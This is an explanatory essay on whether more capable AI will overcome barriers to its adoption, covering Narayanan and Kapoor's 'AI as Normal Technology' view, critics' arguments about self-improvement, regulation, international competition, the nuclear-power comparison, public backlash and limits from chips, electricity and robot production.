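Sales figures can't show what a company does with a model it doesn't sell. When OpenAI's agents improve the company's next model, no customer pays for the work, so the gain doesn't appear in revenue until that model is released. Spending on chips and electricity appears in economic data, but it doesn't show whether the research is going well. OpenAI's report on its own agents gives outsiders a much more direct view, and a rise from 46% to 90% in the share of tasks they complete would be a clearer warning than any growth figure. But OpenAI publishes the report voluntarily and could stop. Amodei's proposed legislation would place outside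 evaluators in the leading companies, where they could see the models that the public can't.

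## Does more capable AI wear down the barriers to its own use?

A barrier matters less if better AI can shorten the delay it causes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", think most of the delay comes from processes that a better model can't speed up. Their critics expect a sufficiently capable system to overcome the barriers itself. If the critics are right, barriers that look solid today could fall in quick succession.

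### Four stages with four speed limits

The essay describes four stages between invention and widespread use. Narayanan calls them methods, products, early adoption and adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay. In the last stage, people and organisations change what they do. With AI that writes code, for example, everyone might end up with software made just for them.

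Different factors limit the speed of each stage. New methods depend on chips and on researchers' willingness to try unfashionable ideas. Products often depend on knowledge that organisations have never written down, and users have to learn what the products get wrong. Adaptation can require new laws or agreement among many organisations, so it can stall altogether. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

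Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because the system has to learn from real operation while making very few mistakes. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took over two decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had also compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old.

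In that essay they reported seeing no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. The sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used without FDA clearance looks like an exception. It suggests that adoption is slow partly because somebody makes buyers test a system first, and that the danger of a task alone doesn't slow adoption.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) reports that the accuracy of leading companies' models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that scores 70% succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can hand it those tasks. But if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check all its work.

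Small gains in reliability can make a big difference to long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the job about 90% of the time. So even if reliability improves gradually, whole jobs might go from impractical to practical fairly quickly.

Automating one task perfectly may not speed up a whole job much. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly, an engineer would do only 1.5 times as much work.

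### What would change Narayanan's mind?

AI might not have to learn inside real organisations if skills transfer well from settings where practice is cheap. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, raised this possibility with Narayanan in April 2025. Perhaps ten million attempts at video games would leave a system needing 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of ten million. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed several observations that would count against his view:

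- a demanding real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that a company developed mostly in a lab
- an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- a general assistant, by 2025 or 2026, that sent emails and booked flights well enough for him to want it
- evidence from inside AI companies that AI was leading teams and making purchasing decisions.

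OpenAI's November figures on its research agents are a partial example of the last one, but the agents still do pieces of work for human researchers, which is well short of leading a team. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and being fully automated.

Cotra's main worry was that AI's effects would arrive late and all at once. Companies might put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested, use AI mostly for research, and turn to the wider economy only when they had a far more capable system. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment, but he supported rules that would let outsiders see whether companies were doing this.

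She also argued that they were asking different questions. The most cautious adopters determine when AI does every job, but not where it first causes serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they note that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal gang, for example, doesn't need a licence or a billing code. Harmful uses of AI could therefore spread well before many of the beneficial ones, which would give the public a reason to support tighter rules.

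### From describing barriers to reforming them

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI's economic effects to take decades, but they now pay more attention to what could prove them wrong. In their 2025 guide, they doubted that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's design wouldn't remove the bottlenecks outside it. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did start to improve itself. In July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, perhaps from self-improving AI. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and planned regular tests of whether it could do open-ended AI research (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*).

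They now also want to remove some of the barriers. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know whether trials could be faster. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans".

This position overlaps with the threshold view. In the keynote, Narayanan said that AI already has the economic potential without better models, and that regulation often prohibits productive uses of today's systems. He expects this large deployment gap to close over a couple of decades as people deal with reliability, missing knowledge, old computer systems and restrictive laws. But if one reform removed the legal barriers to many uses, the uses that needed little reorganisation could spread much faster.

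### How a capable system might clear its own path

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this disagreement the "diffusion crux" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. A crux is a question whose answer would change people's forecasts, and here the question is how quickly AI would transform the economy and society once it could do most economically valuable work.

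One argument for rapid diffusion is that more capable AI would be easier to fit into a firm. Employees now usually have to adapt their work to the software. A more capable system could read the firm's manuals, operate its old programs and ask staff about anything that isn't written down. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a small example of a product removing an obstacle. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason for longer before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically, and their use rose dramatically.

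AI can also do much of the work of getting permission. Suppose a company spends nine months preparing an application for a medical device and the regulator takes six months to review it. If AI cuts the preparation to a week, the total falls from 15 months to just over six. But companies may also submit more applications if they take less work to prepare. If the regulator can review 100 a year and starts receiving 300, its backlog after one year is 200, and the next applicant waits two years. Narayanan describes a similar effect in the courts, where AI has made lawsuits easier to file and so created more work for lawyers. Regulators would have to use AI too, and the law might have to let them rely on it.

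As AI improves, refusing it also does more harm. A hospital gives up little by rejecting a tool that saves one patient in 100,000. If the tool saves one in 100, and most other hospitals use it, bereaved families may sue the hospital that doesn't. Doctors generally have to meet the standard of care that competent colleagues provide, so the fear of lawsuits that once kept AI out of hospitals could later push the last few hospitals without it to adopt it.

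Self-improvement would speed up each of these steps. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make the limits they describe irrelevant. Narayanan answers that some bottlenecks lie outside any computer. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Better AI might pick drugs that are more likely to succeed, but researchers would still have to wait five years to learn whether a patient survives that long.

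Sarma and colleagues consider the current evidence mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that these were curious early adopters and that the next 100 million apparently took about a year. In one experiment, management consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In another experiment, METR found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are far stronger, so that slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

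Slow diffusion could explain the weak economic effects so far, but so could the early stage of a rapid transformation, when firms are still reorganising. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that more figures of the same kind will settle the question. They think it may take either watching systems far more capable than those of early 2026 run into real barriers, or a theory of how capable a system must be to overcome them.

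A more practical test would compare generations of AI under the same rules. If hospitals in a state with unchanged laws adopt each new generation faster than the last, better AI is probably wearing down the barrier. If use rises only when the law changes, it probably isn't.

### Losing business to other countries

Competition between countries could remove a barrier even if AI does nothing to weaken it directly. In an invented example, ten equal countries each spend $10 billion a year on customer service, and all ban AI from doing it. Once AI services are available abroad, customers in each country with a ban would move up to $4 billion of this spending to those services. Each country that lifts its ban can serve $4 billion of foreign demand.

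| Countries that allow AI | Yearly loss to each country that doesn't |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.4 billion |
| 2 | $1.0 billion |
| 3 | $1.7 billion |
| 4 | $2.7 billion |
| 5 | $4.0 billion |

If every government lifts its ban once its country is losing $1.5 billion a year, the first two countries to lift their bans don't lead any others to follow. When a third does so, the other seven follow at once. They would follow one by one if governments differed a lot in how much loss they could bear.

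A country that bans driverless taxis loses no taxi business to the countries that allow them, however many there are, because people in Vienna can't use taxis in Shenzhen. Competition between countries therefore puts most pressure on rules about work that people can buy from a distance, such as programming, customer service and manufacturing, where AI already faces relatively few legal barriers. It puts much less pressure on rules about local services such as taxis and hands-on medical care, where the barriers are higher.

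### The nuclear counterexample

Nuclear power is an example of governments rejecting a technology that their neighbours used successfully. Austria built a nuclear power station and then voted in 1978 not to switch it on. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its reactors. Germany closed its last three in April 2023. France, which borders both Italy and Germany, has got most of its electricity from reactors since the mid-1980s. It also sells electricity to its neighbours, so they can get some of the benefit without changing their own rules, much as European farmers buy genetically modified soya that few of them are allowed to grow.

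Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear power to argue that countries won't race to deploy AI carelessly, though their argument leaves out military AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. Its accidents mostly harm the country that has them, and in many places the fear of them produced a powerful backlash.

Nuclear power may have offered too small a gain to be a good test. People disagree about how cheap it would be under better rules, and countries without it can burn gas or build wind and solar farms instead. Even if a country spent 3% of its income on electricity and nuclear power halved the bill, it would save only 1.5% of its income. But if AI let one country grow by 10% a year while an otherwise identical neighbour grew by 2%, the first would be more than twice as rich as the second after ten years.

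A government that legalises an AI service might also see results before the next election, whereas one that changes its mind about nuclear power may wait a decade for the first new reactor.

A larger gain from using a technology still doesn't guarantee that countries will relax their restrictions on it together. When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022 and energy prices soared, Germany kept its last reactors running three and a half months longer than planned. Belgium, facing the same crisis, decided to keep two of its reactors running for another ten years.

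Military competition can break down barriers faster than economic competition. Japan had severely restricted foreign trade for over 200 years when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access, and it agreed to open two ports less than nine months later. If governments came to believe that AI would decide wars, they might drop their restrictions on it just as quickly, though perhaps only for armies and research laboratories, leaving restrictions on civilian uses such as AI doctors in place.

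### Why better AI can meet more resistance

Software that can do all of a job worries more people than software that can do a fifth of it. Taxi drivers' unions have already helped to stop bills on driverless cars. As AI improves, it threatens more occupations, including some with more political influence than taxi driving, such as medicine and law.

People can oppose AI over jobs before many people have lost theirs. The "AI as Normal Technology" essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in his 2026 keynote Narayanan said that their employment was more or less stable and that the number of radiologists had grown. He still warned AI researchers that the political backlash would be stronger if they simply accepted that AI would do much of their work.

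In October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Some people who build AI also want help slowing down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

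The poll asked about AI development, and many people who think development is too fast may still want an AI service that saves them money. Voters might support limits on training new models while accepting wider use of existing ones. But when 64% of adults want slower progress, a politician who blocks a particular use of AI probably takes little risk.

The number of accidents can rise even as AI becomes safer. If driverless cars had a tenth as many crashes per mile as before but drove 100 times as far, they would have ten times as many crashes. The public sees each crash in the news, even though regulators may look at the rate.

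The effect of an accident depends on whom people blame. Cruise, a driverless-car company that expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence in California and later shut down its taxi business. Waymo kept its licence and later opened in many more cities. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that the market and regulators reward safety. The national freeze after the Wuhan stoppage was much broader, since it also held back companies whose cars had kept running.

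If opposition to allowing AI grows along with the benefit of allowing it, a barrier can last for years while the deployment gap it creates widens, and the barrier may never fall.

### Chips, power lines and robots

When a barrier falls, use can rise only as far as the supply of machines allows. A company can copy software at almost no cost, but running the copies takes chips and electricity. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Slow grid connections hold growth back, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins chips into working units. Planned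 projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply.

Doubling in about five years means growth of roughly 15% a year. The amount of work AI does can grow much faster, because chips and models keep getting more efficient. If the AI work done per unit of electricity doubled every year, total work could grow 2.3-fold a year. Even then, if data centres were already full, they would need more than a year to meet a tripling of demand.

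A newly legal use of AI can grow without new data centres if it can outbid existing uses for computing power. Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, which would price out uses such as making short videos of little value. If a state allowed AI to treat patients, medical companies could buy computing power now used to make videos. Use in medicine would jump, while the total amount of computing used for AI would stay the same.

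AI's demand for memory chips can also slow its own spread by making cheap phones scarcer. For many people in poorer countries, a cheap phone is the only way to use a chatbot. The market researcher IDC expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall by about two thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

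Cars and robots can't move from one use or country to another as easily as computing power can. If the United States legalised driverless taxis everywhere and people wanted a million of them, factories that built 50,000 a year would take 20 years to supply them. If the factories doubled their output every year, they would finish in the fifth year, which is fast for a car industry but slow compared with telehealth's rise in the spring of 2020.

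Robots that can work outside factories start from an even smaller base. The world's factories installed a little over half a million industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms fixed in one place. If a country allowed robots to care for a million elderly people at home, it would need about a million robots, equal to about two years of global installations at that rate, and hardly any factories yet make suitable robots in large numbers.
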